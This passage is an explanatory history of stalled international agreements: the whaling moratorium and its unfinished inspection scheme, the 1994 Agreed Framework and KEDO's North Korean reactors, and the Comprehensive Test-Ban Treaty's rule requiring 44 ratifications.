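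In the same amendments, the drafters wrote a more exact rule for subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples. It is based on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. If a stock is at or above the level that produces this yield, hunters may take whales from it as long as total removals do not exceed 90% of that yield.

### How the Revised Management Procedure works

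The Commission's earlier method of setting catch limits required information about whale stocks that scientists often lacked. After 1982 its Scientific Committee reviewed the state of the stocks and spent more than eight years designing the Revised Management Procedure, a method that could work with poor data. The 1990 deadline passed before the committee had finished.

The core of the procedure is a catch limit algorithm. According to a Norwegian Computing Center description of its own code, the algorithm's two inputs are the record of past annual catches and a series of abundance estimates with a measure of their precision. The algorithm runs a simple population model with many values for the stock's original size and productivity, and gives the most weight to the values that best fit the catches and surveys.

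Each set of values implies a catch limit. If the stock is below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero. Above that level, the limit is three times the productivity rate, multiplied by the number of whales and by how far the stock's percentage exceeds 54%. For example, a stock of 50,000 whales at 74% of its original size, with a productivity rate of 1%, would have a limit of 300 whales a year. The algorithm then picks a value slightly below the middle of the range of these limits, so poor data tend to produce low limits.

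Whales live too long for scientists to test such a rule on real populations, so they ran it on simulated ones, with errors in the catch records, the abundance estimates and the assumed biology (Hammond and Donovan 2024). The scientists also tested different assumptions about how separate stocks mix, because a limit that is safe for a whole region could still wipe out one small stock within it.

The Commission accepted a draft of the procedure in 1992 but did not put it into use, and Philip Hammond, who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest the following year. In 1994 the Commission accepted the finished version.

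### The inspection scheme

The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) describes the procedure as "the main scientific component" of a wider scheme. It bars anyone from implementing the procedure until all other parts of the scheme are in the Schedule. One reason was that the Commission had recently learned that Soviet fleets had killed substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales without declaring them.

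The list of matters to settle grew over the next decade.

| Year | What the Commission required or was negotiating |
|---|---|
| 1982 | An assessment by 1990 and consideration of other limits |
| 1994 | Inspectors and observers, more international collaboration in surveys, a way to keep total catches within limits, and new Schedule text |
| 1998 | Limits that cover all deaths caused by people |
| 2001 | The level of observer coverage, vessel tracking, DNA records of every whale killed, checks on whale products in shops, and funding |
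| 2004 | Also animal welfare, compliance measures, whaling under scientific permits, and sanctuaries |

Under the 1998 International Whaling Commission resolution, whales that drown in fishing nets or die in collisions with ships are subtracted from the number that whalers may take. Progress on the original items was slow, and the Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) lists the same three unfinished elements that the Commission had identified in 1996.

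In 2004 the Commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a complete package under which commercial whaling would resume in stages, starting with about five years in national waters only. Most boats would carry inspectors or observers, governments would keep DNA registers, and a committee would report infringements. Paragraph 10(e) would become invalid on a specified date.

Some governments thought this was a good basis for further work. Others found the checks too weak, disputed how members would share the costs, or objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the ban. The last objection was probably the hardest to negotiate over, because whaling states had little reason to accept expensive inspections that would not lead to any whaling.

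In 2005, Japan called a vote on a version of the scheme that would have lifted the ban. It needed 39 votes in favour and received 23, with 29 against and five abstentions. The members then voted 25 to three, with 28 abstentions, to keep talking. A working group met in Cambridge early in 2006 and postponed further collective work. At that year's annual meeting, it confirmed that the talks were at an impasse.

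The International Whaling Commission's *Chronological Overview* records that members began discussing the organisation's future in 2007. Those talks produced a compromise draft with actual catch limits. The International Whaling Commission (2010) identified the limits and international trade as the two hardest points, and the members did not adopt the draft.

### Why inaction keeps the ban

In June 2006 the Commission declared by 33 votes to 32 that the ban was no longer necessary (Taipei Times, 2006). The declaration had no legal effect. Changing the Schedule would have required 49 of those 65 votes.

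Twelve years later the majority had reversed. Digital Journal reported that in September 2018 members voted 40 to 27 for a non-binding declaration, proposed by Brazil, that whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity. Those 40 governments had 60% of the votes, which would not have been enough to adopt a ban if none had existed, but keeping the existing one takes only slightly more than a quarter.

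The rule obstructs new conservation measures too. A proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary, which would also require a Schedule amendment, failed by a single vote in 2024, according to Kämmerer (2026) in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, a daily account by the German campaign group Pro Wildlife.

Finishing the inspection scheme would not have removed this obstacle. Under the 1994 resolution, the Scientific Committee would calculate each catch limit, but the Commission, the same divided group of governments, would still have to approve it.

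### Norway, Iceland and Japan

Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected to paragraph 10(e), so its zero catch limits did not bind them, as stated in a Soviet note in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985). In the first Antarctic season under the ban, Japanese and Soviet fleets together caught 4,969 minke whales, according to figures in the Commission's *Total catches*.

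Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and has kept its objection to the ban. It still catches many minke whales every year (Kehayova, *Hvorfor fortsetter Norge å fange hval?*, November 2026).

Iceland had not objected in 1982. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the paragraph (reproduced on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database). Iceland undertook not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress. It would also consider itself free to resume if the Commission completed the scheme but did not lift the ban "within reasonable time". Sweden objected to the reservation. In effect, the reservation set a date, missing from the original paragraph, after which the ban could end for Iceland, and it left Iceland to judge whether the conditions had been met. Iceland resumed commercial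 whaling in 2006, the year the talks collapsed.

Japan withdrew its objection in the late 1980s and then hunted under the convention's exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify for that exemption. At the 2018 meeting, Japan proposed commercial catch limits for certain species and a change that would have made future limits easier to adopt, but the proposal failed by 27 votes to 41. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* shows that members adopted new limits for subsistence hunting at the same meeting, so they could still agree on limits when they accepted the purpose of the hunt.

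Japan announced its withdrawal that December. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial whaling in Japan's own waters began in July. Japan's RMP Team, a group of scientists, calculated catch limits for sei, Bryde's and minke whales "in line with" the Commission's procedure. But the team used a tuning level of 0.6, which is meant to leave a stock at about 60% of its original size in the long run. The Commission had chosen 72%, which allows smaller catches. The Fisheries Agency of Japan published catch limits for fin whales in 2023.

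By leaving, Japan also gave up hunting in the Antarctic, which many opponents of whaling had wanted for decades. The drawback for them was that the Commission no longer has authority over Japan. Governments now use the Revised Management Procedure for commercial whaling only on their own authority, with settings they choose and without the international inspection scheme that was supposed to accompany it.

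### Whether the Commission broke its promise

Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, argues that the Commission never kept its promise to review the ban. Morishita worked at a Japanese government fisheries institute, but the Commission's documents support part of the argument. Paragraph 10(e) refers only to scientific advice. The Commission accepted the scientists' method in 1994 but still would not use it, and its own account describes the additional requirements as partly non-scientific.

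Some of the governments negotiating those requirements did not want whaling at all. In a paper on the Commission's future, the UK government opposes all whaling except limited subsistence hunts. Just Food, a trade publication, quotes Elliot Morley, then a British minister, conceding that the Commission's founders had meant it to enable sustainable whaling. Morley added that "all organisations have to evolve" and promised in the same statement to work towards the inspection scheme. Probably no scheme could have persuaded such a government to vote for catch limits.

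The first argument for keeping the ban concerns cheating. Past catches are one of the algorithm's two inputs, so the false Soviet figures were a scientific problem as well as a legal one. The simulations had allowed for errors in catch records, and in 1994 the Commission asked the Scientific Committee to assess the implications of the newly discovered errors. But no algorithm can stop a fleet from exceeding its limit. The Commission had already included inspection among the main elements of the scheme in 1992, when it accepted the draft procedure.

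A paper from the FAO, the UN's food agency, gives other reasons for keeping the ban. Many people had come to think that killing whales was inherently cruel and met no human need, and that whales belonged to all of humanity, if to anyone. Whale watching had also become a business that conflicted with hunting. These reasons are not scientific advice about whale stocks, but paragraph 10(e) only obliges governments to "consider" new limits, and by the Commission's own account, attitudes to whaling were part of the 1982 decision.

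The demand for inspection seems justified on this evidence. The refusal to end the ban even with a completed scheme is harder to reconcile with the 1982 wording, although the refusal did not breach it. The wider dispute about drafting and politics includes whether a more precise paragraph would have changed the outcome.

### The 2026 meeting

The Commission met in Hobart, Australia, from 27 September to 2 October 2026, forty years after the ban took effect. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales, which Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo co-sponsored. Its main proposal was a task force to assess reviving the Revised Management Procedure, according to a statement by the campaign group OceanCare, *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially. OceanCare links the country's position to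 Japanese aid, which its commissioner put at more than 200 million dollars over two decades.

The resolution needed only a simple majority, but it could not have changed the Schedule. Similar texts had failed to reach a vote in 2022 and 2024. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada withdrew this one on the last day, also without a vote. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary failed again too.

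Iceland may now stop whaling for its own reasons. Its government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could permanently ban the hunt, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). By 9 September 2026, Iceland's whalers had caught 80 of the 150 fin whales in that season's quota.

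## 1994 to 2006: the reactors promised to North Korea

The reactors promised to North Korea depended on a staged exchange, whereas ending the whaling ban would have required a three-quarters vote. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States agreed to arrange two nuclear power reactors for it by a target date of 2003. The project was about a third complete when its sponsors cancelled it in 2006.

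### The crisis of 1993 and 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept the inspections it requires until 1992. At Yongbyon, it had a small reactor and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium, all from one batch of damaged fuel. But inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO 1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch 2002), a briefing for Congress, cites a 1993 US intelligence estimate of about 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs.

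In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, after Washington agreed to high-level talks. In July the North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, offered to stay in the treaty in exchange for two light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor. Quinones, who was the State Department's North Korea officer at the time, recalls in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* (2006) that nobody on the US team thought Washington would agree. The Soviet Union had made North Korea almost the same promise in 1985 but collapsed before building anything.

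In May 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the small reactor without letting inspectors set any aside for measurement, which destroyed much of the evidence of how it had run the reactor. The United States proposed UN sanctions, and the two countries came close to war. In June North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, met the former US president Jimmy Carter and offered to freeze the programme. The Clinton administration dropped the sanctions proposal and returned to talks. Kim died in July, but the negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October.

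### What each side promised

The text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), is four pages long. The table lists its main exchanges, with some details that the parties added in a supply agreement the following year.

| North Korea | United States and partners | When due |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze its reactors and related plants and let the IAEA monitor them | Give assurances about the new reactors and interim energy | Freeze complete within one month |
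| Keep the freeze in place | Supply heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first new reactor is complete | First delivery within three months |
| Reduce barriers to trade and open a liaison office | Do the same | Trade within three months, embassies "as progress is made" |
| Carry out the two Koreas' joint declaration against nuclear weapons | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | No date |
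| Come into full compliance with its inspection agreement | Build a "significant portion" of the reactor project first, and deliver key nuclear components afterwards | No date |
| Send the 8,000 used fuel rods abroad | Deliver the key components for the first reactor | Removal starts when delivery starts |
| Dismantle the frozen plants | Complete both reactors | Target date of 2003 |

North Korea's graphite-moderated reactors were to be replaced with light-water reactors, whose plutonium is harder to use in weapons. North Korea also could not make light-water reactor fuel itself, so US officials thought they would be able to control its supply. Niksch notes that some outside experts still worried, because the first load of fuel could yield plenty of plutonium before anyone cut off the next.

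The framework was a political agreement with a target date rather than a deadline. To make the promise more credible, Clinton pledged in a letter to use "the full powers of my office" to provide the reactors if the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control (*US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, 1994). But this pledge was "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress", and Clinton set no date and named nobody to decide who was at fault for a failure. The Republican Party, which largely opposed the deal, won both houses of Congress the next month.

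The United States received its main benefit, the freeze, almost at once, while North Korea's main benefit was at least nine years away. The deal resembles the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in this respect, except that North Korea could take its concession back. It kept the frozen plants intact. GAO reports that North Korea even ran some of the reprocessing equipment briefly each month, under observation, so that the equipment would work if the deal collapsed.

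### The inspection that had to come before the reactors

One sentence of the framework set the condition for delivering the reactors. Once a "significant portion" of the project was complete, "but before delivery of key nuclear components", North Korea had to comply fully with its inspection agreement, including by taking every step the IAEA considered necessary to verify its 1992 declaration. This left the IAEA to certify compliance, although it had not signed the framework.

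The supply agreement defined both parts of the condition. "Significant portion" meant that the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings were complete but its major systems were not yet inside. "Key nuclear components" were items on an international list of controlled exports that a reactor cannot run without, including the system that makes steam for the turbine.

North Korea's 1992 agreement with the IAEA, which was still in force, already required these inspections. The framework therefore let North Korea postpone a binding obligation until other countries had built most of a power station. Critics objected that this rewarded it for breaking its obligations. US officials replied that North Korea would not compromise on this point, and that it had also accepted limits that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not impose, such as dismantling its reprocessing plant.

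Each government thought that waiting protected it. US officials told GAO that if North Korea refused to let inspectors verify its past, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. They also understood that North Korea saw delayed verification as leverage to make the United States deliver. Both calculations made sense, but they left no time for the inspection. The IAEA expected to need three to four years to establish how much plutonium North Korea had made, and *Another KEDO delay*, a report in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, estimated three to five years even with full cooperation.

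| Date | Stage of the project | Why each side could wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Site still undeveloped | North Korea tells the IAEA that verification cannot begin until a significant portion is complete |
| 1999 | Year in which US officials had originally expected verification to begin; main construction contract signed in December | North Korea still owes no verification, because hardly anything stands on the site |
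| 2002 | First concrete in August | Washington wants inspections to start now; North Korea cites the agreed order |
| 2005 (forecast) | Buildings ready for nuclear components | North Korea's compliance falls due, but the United States will not release components until the IAEA has finished |
| 2008 to 2009 (implied) | Earliest delivery if a three-to-four-year inspection starts in 2005 | North Korea has no electricity from the reactors, so it has not begun to dismantle its own |

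The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, pressed North Korea to begin allowing inspections early. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, said in November that compliance was "not a matter of showing up the day before" the components arrived. North Korean officials feared that the United States would abandon the reactors once the inspections were done, according to NTI, a US organisation that studies nuclear threats.

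North Korea had the better reading of the text, and GAO found North Korea's refusal consistent with the framework's time frames. The US demand was practical because the buildings would have stood empty for years without an early start to the inspection. The negotiators could have avoided the problem by setting dates for the inspection, but the chief US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, did not want to commit to a delivery schedule.

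Waiting also made the condition harder to satisfy. The fuel rods held radioactive traces that could reveal the small reactor's history, but some of these were decaying. The reprocessing plant's waste tanks held more evidence, but North Korea would not let inspectors install instruments to detect any changes to the contents. From 1995 the IAEA repeatedly warned that any chance of verifying the declaration "might be lost" without an early agreement on preserving information. North Korea answered that it would provide the information when it was due. By then, inspectors might not have been able to reach a firm conclusion even with full cooperation.

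### KEDO and the cost of the reactors

The reactors were expected to cost about 4.6 billion dollars, more than the United States was willing to pay alone. In March 1995 the United States founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) with South Korea and Japan. KEDO's main jobs were to build the reactors and to supply oil until the first one ran. The European Union joined in 1997 and received a seat on the executive board.

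North Korea initially refused to deal with KEDO or to accept South Korean reactors. *The Unfinished Project* (Chang, 2006), an account by the chairman of KEDO's board, reports that North Korea called the reactors a "Trojan Horse". South Korea, which was to pay most of the cost, insisted on its own model. The parties settled the dispute by describing the reactors in technical terms, without naming their country of origin. They signed the supply agreement on 15 December 1995, almost eight months after the framework's target date.

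The agreement required North Korea to repay the cost of the reactors over 20 years without interest, starting when each reactor was complete, although some KEDO members doubted that it would ever repay. According to the White House's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995), KEDO would draw up a schedule with a target date of 2003 that was "mutually conditional" with North Korea's own steps. A delay by one side could therefore excuse a delay by the other.

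KEDO lost several more years before serious building began. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine landed commandos in South Korea and ran aground, and the partners suspended work until North Korea apologised. KEDO broke ground at Kumho, on the north-east coast, in August 1997. A financial crisis then hit South Korea, and in August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan. The members did not agree how to divide the cost until that November. South Korea agreed to pay 3.22 billion dollars, Japan 1 billion and the European Union 76 million, which left about 300 million dollars of the estimate unfunded.

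KEDO signed its main contract with South Korea's state electricity company in December 1999. By then the 2003 date was impossible to meet, but nobody had revised it. The site first needed a port, roads and housing, and excavation for the reactor buildings did not start until September 2001. Workers poured the first concrete in August 2002. When North Korea withdrew its labourers in 2001 to demand higher pay, KEDO brought in workers from Uzbekistan, which cost more than the raise would have.

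By the end of 2004, South Korea had contributed $1.36 billion to KEDO, Japan $481 million, the United States $405 million and the European Union $121 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*. Nearly all the US money paid for oil. Chang recalls that South Koreans resented paying most of the bill for the reactors while Washington took the credit.

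*KEDO* (Aoki 2017), a study of how the organisation worked, identifies other obstacles that would have remained even if the inspections had succeeded. North Korea's electricity grid could not have carried the output of even one reactor, and no KEDO member wanted to pay for an upgrade, which would have cost more than a billion dollars. Component suppliers worried about who would pay for an accident. The design used US technology, so North Korea also needed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, which Congress could have blocked. The reactors therefore depended on more governments and more decisions than the four-page framework suggests.

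### The oil deliveries

The oil was easier to deliver than the reactors, and North Korea treated it as a sign of whether Washington was serious. In January 1995 the US Secretary of State told Congress that the US share of the whole project would cost 20 to 30 million dollars a year. The oil alone cost about 30 million dollars that year and more than 100 million in 2001. KEDO borrowed to buy the oil and often delivered it late. By 1998 KEDO owed 47 million dollars, a senator complained at a Senate hearing.

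The late oil deliveries disrupted other parts of the exchange. American technicians were sealing the 8,000 fuel rods in canisters for storage, which the United States had started late for lack of money. In May 1998, with more than 90% of the rods sealed, North Korea halted the work to protest the slow deliveries, according to Niksch. It agreed to resume in August. Quinones, who worked on the project in its early stages, remembers no North Korean obstruction and blames the delays on American funding.

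North Korea complained about late oil deliveries, but Quinones reports that its old power stations kept breaking down and could not burn all the oil they received, so it eventually dumped some in pits. North Korea was still entitled to the deliveries, but the delays were probably not a major cause of its electricity shortage.

The steps towards normal relations were also slow. Negotiators settled most of the technical details of the liaison offices by April 1995, but the offices never opened. Niksch attributes this to North Korean reluctance, while Quinones traces the loss of momentum to December 1994, when North Korea shot down a US army helicopter that had strayed over the border. The United States eased a few sanctions in January 1995 and most of the rest only in June 2000, after North Korea had agreed to suspend long-range missile tests.

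### The collapse of 2002 and 2003

Suspicion of secret nuclear work had damaged the deal before. In 1998 newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies suspected such work at an underground site at Kumchangri. North Korea let Americans visit the site in exchange for at least 500,000 tons of food aid, and the visitors found no evidence of nuclear activity. But Niksch reports that in March 2000 Clinton told Congress he could not rule out a North Korean effort to acquire enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb without plutonium.

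US intelligence then found that North Korea was pursuing equipment for a uranium enrichment programme. American diplomats raised this in Pyongyang in October 2002 and reported that North Korean officials had admitted having one. North Korea at first denied having said so but later acknowledged a programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

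The framework's freeze covered graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities but did not mention enrichment. North Korea had also promised to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to allow its inspection agreement to operate, and to take steps to carry out its joint declaration with South Korea, which bans enrichment plants. A secret enrichment programme therefore broke the deal, but not the plutonium freeze.

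Events then moved quickly.

- In November 2002, KEDO's board stopped the oil deliveries, starting with December's.
- On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants.
- On 31 December, the IAEA's inspectors left the country after North Korea expelled them.
- On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day.

The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea argued that it had given notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal with one day left, so it had to wait only one more day. The treaty has no procedure for suspending a notice and reviving it ten years later. The Arms Control Association describes North Korea's status as ambiguous.

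Construction at Kumho continued for almost another year. Chang describes a policy of "invisible slowdown", under which KEDO cut work to a minimum to put pressure on North Korea. KEDO formally suspended the project for a year from December 2003 and renewed the suspension in 2004. The State Department had already declared that the project had no future. South Korea tried to save the project, but in July 2005 it offered to send electricity across the border if North Korea gave up its nuclear programme and the Kumho project ended.

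The dispute over the order of steps then resumed. In September 2005 the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia agreed to discuss light-water reactors "at an appropriate time". The next day, North Korea said it would need the reactors before it dismantled anything. The chief US negotiator, Christopher Hill, understood the phrase to mean after complete dismantlement and a return to full inspections.

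KEDO withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and terminated the project on 31 May. KEDO's website attributes the termination to North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to perform the steps in the supply agreement. SpaceWar reported that North Korea blamed the United States and complained of huge economic losses. The reactors were 34.5% complete, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*, and had cost about $1.5 billion. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006, according to an article on ReliefWeb.

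### Cheating, delay and opposition to the deal

The case against North Korea is that it made a false declaration about its plutonium, then accepted oil and construction work while secretly pursuing another route to a bomb. Its missile launch and submarine landing did not breach the framework's nuclear terms, but they destroyed much of the political support the reactors needed in Japan, South Korea and the United States.

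North Korea's reason for turning to enrichment is less clear. It may have intended to cheat from the start, or wanted insurance as the reactors fell further behind schedule. The first public American doubts about enrichment date from 2000, when the project was already several years late, so the timing fits either motive.

The United States also caused delays. Quinones puts much of the blame on Gallucci's assurance to Congress in November 1994 that South Korea and Japan would pay for the deal. When officials later asked for money, congressional staff reminded them of his assurance. Congress also attached conditions, such as requiring the president to certify progress in talks before releasing funds.

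But Congress approved the administration's full requests for KEDO for fiscal years 1996 to 1999. It cut the request for 2000 from $55 million to $35 million, and Clinton found another $18 million elsewhere. The oil debts were therefore due in good part to the administration's low estimates and its failure to raise enough from other governments. Congress had even less to do with the late reactors, because South Korea and Japan were financing them. North Korea's objections to the South Korean design and the long argument over sharing costs caused more of that delay.

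Some of the people responsible for carrying out the deal wanted it to fail. President Kim Young-sam of South Korea had offered to fund most of the reactor project, but Quinones writes that Kim expected the North to collapse and preferred to contain it. Many Republicans in Congress shared that hope. John Bolton, then the US under-secretary of state for arms control, later called the intelligence about the North's enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the framework.

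Bolton's remark suggests that some officials were looking for a reason to leave, though it does not show that the evidence was false. The Arms Control Association argues that the administration could have demanded an end to enrichment while keeping the framework. That would have been hard to defend at home, since it meant buying oil for a government that had just been caught cheating. But the decision to stop the oil did harm, because within a month North Korea announced the end of the plutonium freeze, the part of the deal that had worked best.

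### What the freeze achieved

The freeze lasted from November 1994 to December 2002 and covered five facilities: the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two larger reactors under construction. IAEA inspectors stayed in the country throughout, using seals, cameras and visits at as little as 20 minutes' notice. They disagreed with North Korea over access to some buildings and over missing reactor parts, but GAO found the IAEA was confident that operations and construction had stopped.

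The small reactor could produce about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, so eight years of operation would have yielded enough for about eight. The stored fuel rods contained another 25 kilograms, according to GAO, which Niksch equates to four or five weapons. By these figures, the freeze kept North Korea from obtaining plutonium for about a dozen bombs, not counting what the larger, unfinished reactors could have produced.

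Estimates that include the larger reactors are much higher. Gallucci calculated that the two larger reactors could produce about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for nearly 30 bombs. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the framework North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by then. At Gallucci's rate, that would have taken a little over three years of full production.

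Hubbard had helped negotiate the deal, and the estimate depends on North Korea finishing reactors that may have been further from completion than US officials believed. The US Secretary of Defense had expected them to be ready in 1995 and 1996, but North Korea told inspectors that it had made only about half the graphite blocks for one reactor and none for the other. The inspectors could not confirm this. The number of weapons prevented is therefore very uncertain, but it was probably at least several times the one or two that US intelligence thought North Korea already had.

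The freeze did not cover the plutonium that North Korea had separated before 1994. North Korea would have had to account for it only when the reactor buildings were ready. The 8,000 fuel rods were still at Yongbyon when the inspectors left, because North Korea did not have to send them abroad until the first nuclear components arrived.

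## 1994 to 2026: the test ban that needs 44 ratifications

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, four months after KEDO cancelled the reactors. It is one of nine states that can each keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force. Diplomats began negotiating the treaty in Geneva in January 1994 and finished in 1996, the deadline that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had set a year earlier. Article XIV requires all 44 states listed in Annex 2 to ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, and after thirty years 35 have done so.

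### What the treaty bans

The treaty forbids each party to carry out a nuclear weapon test explosion or "any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent anyone else from doing so in places it controls. The words "any other" cover civilian blasts, such as those that could be used to reroute a river. China wanted an exemption for these and gave it up only in the final months of the talks, according to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations.

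The ban covers nuclear explosions of any size. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear-weapon states all understand it to prohibit any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Computer simulations and laboratory experiments that don't produce one remain legal. India complained in 1996 that this left the nuclear powers free to keep improving their weapons.

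Earlier treaties had allowed underground nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. Two US-Soviet treaties of the 1970s capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Koplow explains that the treaty is supposed to work by making new weapon designs hard to trust. It does not limit how many weapons a state may own. A government building its first bomb may hesitate to spend heavily on a device it cannot test, and an established nuclear power may hesitate to deploy a new type. The theory has exceptions, such as Israel, which is widely thought to have a substantial arsenal although nobody has proved that it ever carried out a test.

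### The fear of going first

A government that gives up testing while a rival continues may fall behind, so negotiators wanted the ban to bind many states at once. They also wanted certain states included from the start, although they disagreed about which ones. But they knew that any state they named could block the treaty from taking effect.

The test ban negotiators could have copied the simple rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. During the test ban talks, the convention seemed likely to reach 65 without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons. Koplow notes that this made some negotiators determined to avoid the same rule. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple number would not guarantee that any of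 the countries that mattered would join.

The Clinton administration warned the Senate that the United States would lose posts and influence if the chemical weapons treaty started without it, and the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, the month it entered into force. Russia ratified later that year. Johnson concludes that a flexible trigger can put more pressure on reluctant governments than a strict one. The test ban negotiators had finished seven months before the Senate vote, so they could not have learned from this case. But they did know that the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had both entered into force without France and China, and that both countries had joined the latter in 1992.

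### Competing lists

Sweden's 1993 draft required 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states. Australia and Indonesia suggested ratification by any 60 states, and Japan by any 30. The United States could accept a simple number as long as it included the five. France, Russia, Britain and later China wanted to raise the number of states whose ratification was essential to eight by adding India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that seemed able to build nuclear weapons.

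Hardly anyone wanted the treaty to name the eight states. Japan and South Africa feared that doing so would blur the line between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and Arab governments would not accept anything that seemed to legitimise Israel's arsenal. Israel and India objected to being singled out, and some of the five recognised nuclear states did not want to share their special status. In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that covered exactly these eight without naming them, and almost every side complained.

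The negotiators therefore looked for lists that already existed for other purposes. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency's list of 68 states with nuclear technology. Another was the membership of the Conference on Disarmament, which was negotiating the treaty. According to Koplow, the proposed formulas covered between 29 and 93 countries.

The United States suggested two ways to keep a long list from giving every state on it a veto. One was for the treaty to enter into force once 95% of the listed states had ratified it. Iran adapted this idea in its draft treaty of February 1996, which required ratification by 65 of the 68 states on the agency's list. Critics objected that the three missing states could be among the essential eight.

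The other US suggestion was a waiver conference. If the treaty had not entered into force two years after it opened for signature, the states that had ratified it could meet and waive the requirement, provided they included all five nuclear-weapon states. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking", because any one of the five could still block the treaty. China, which wanted ratification by every nuclear-capable state, complained that the proposal discriminated against the five.

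Australia proposed that each state be able to waive the requirement for itself. The model was the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Formally, every state in the region had to ratify that treaty, and outside powers had to ratify two protocols, before it could take effect. But any state could declare, when it ratified or later, that it would not wait for the others. Most did, and within eight years the treaty was in force for about three quarters of the eligible states. Argentina, Brazil and Chile brought it into force for themselves in 1994, and Cuba joined in 2002 as the last of the 33.

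Opponents replied that the Latin American treaty relied on each state's own inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, while a test ban needed a shared monitoring network and an organisation to run it. This objection looks weaker now because the signatories have built most of the network without waiting for the treaty to enter into force.

### How the list reached 44

In January 1996, India proposed a different kind of condition, under which the treaty would enter into force only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. India argued that a test ban without this commitment would freeze nuclear development at unequal levels and favour the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Those five were never going to accept a timetable, and India may not have expected them to. Its own nuclear establishment was pressing for tests, and a government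 that held office for 12 days that May reportedly authorised some.

The Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the talks, produced a complete draft on 28 May. Entry into force now depended on ratification by 37 states that would host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. Ramaker later described this condition as a placeholder, meant to push the delegations into finding something better. Instead, Russia declared the entry-into-force article final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it.

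On 20 June the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that India would not accept wording that affected its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join. Six days later India, which had been cooperating, withdrew its stations from the planned monitoring system because of a rule designed to reward cooperation.

Ramaker also proposed a compromise on 20 June. For the first five years, the treaty could enter into force only if every state on the list ratified it. After that, 75 ratifications would bring it into force automatically unless a ratifying state asked for a conference. The conference could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote, and any state that disagreed could postpone its own membership. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal, and even delegations that liked it thought it was too late to pursue.

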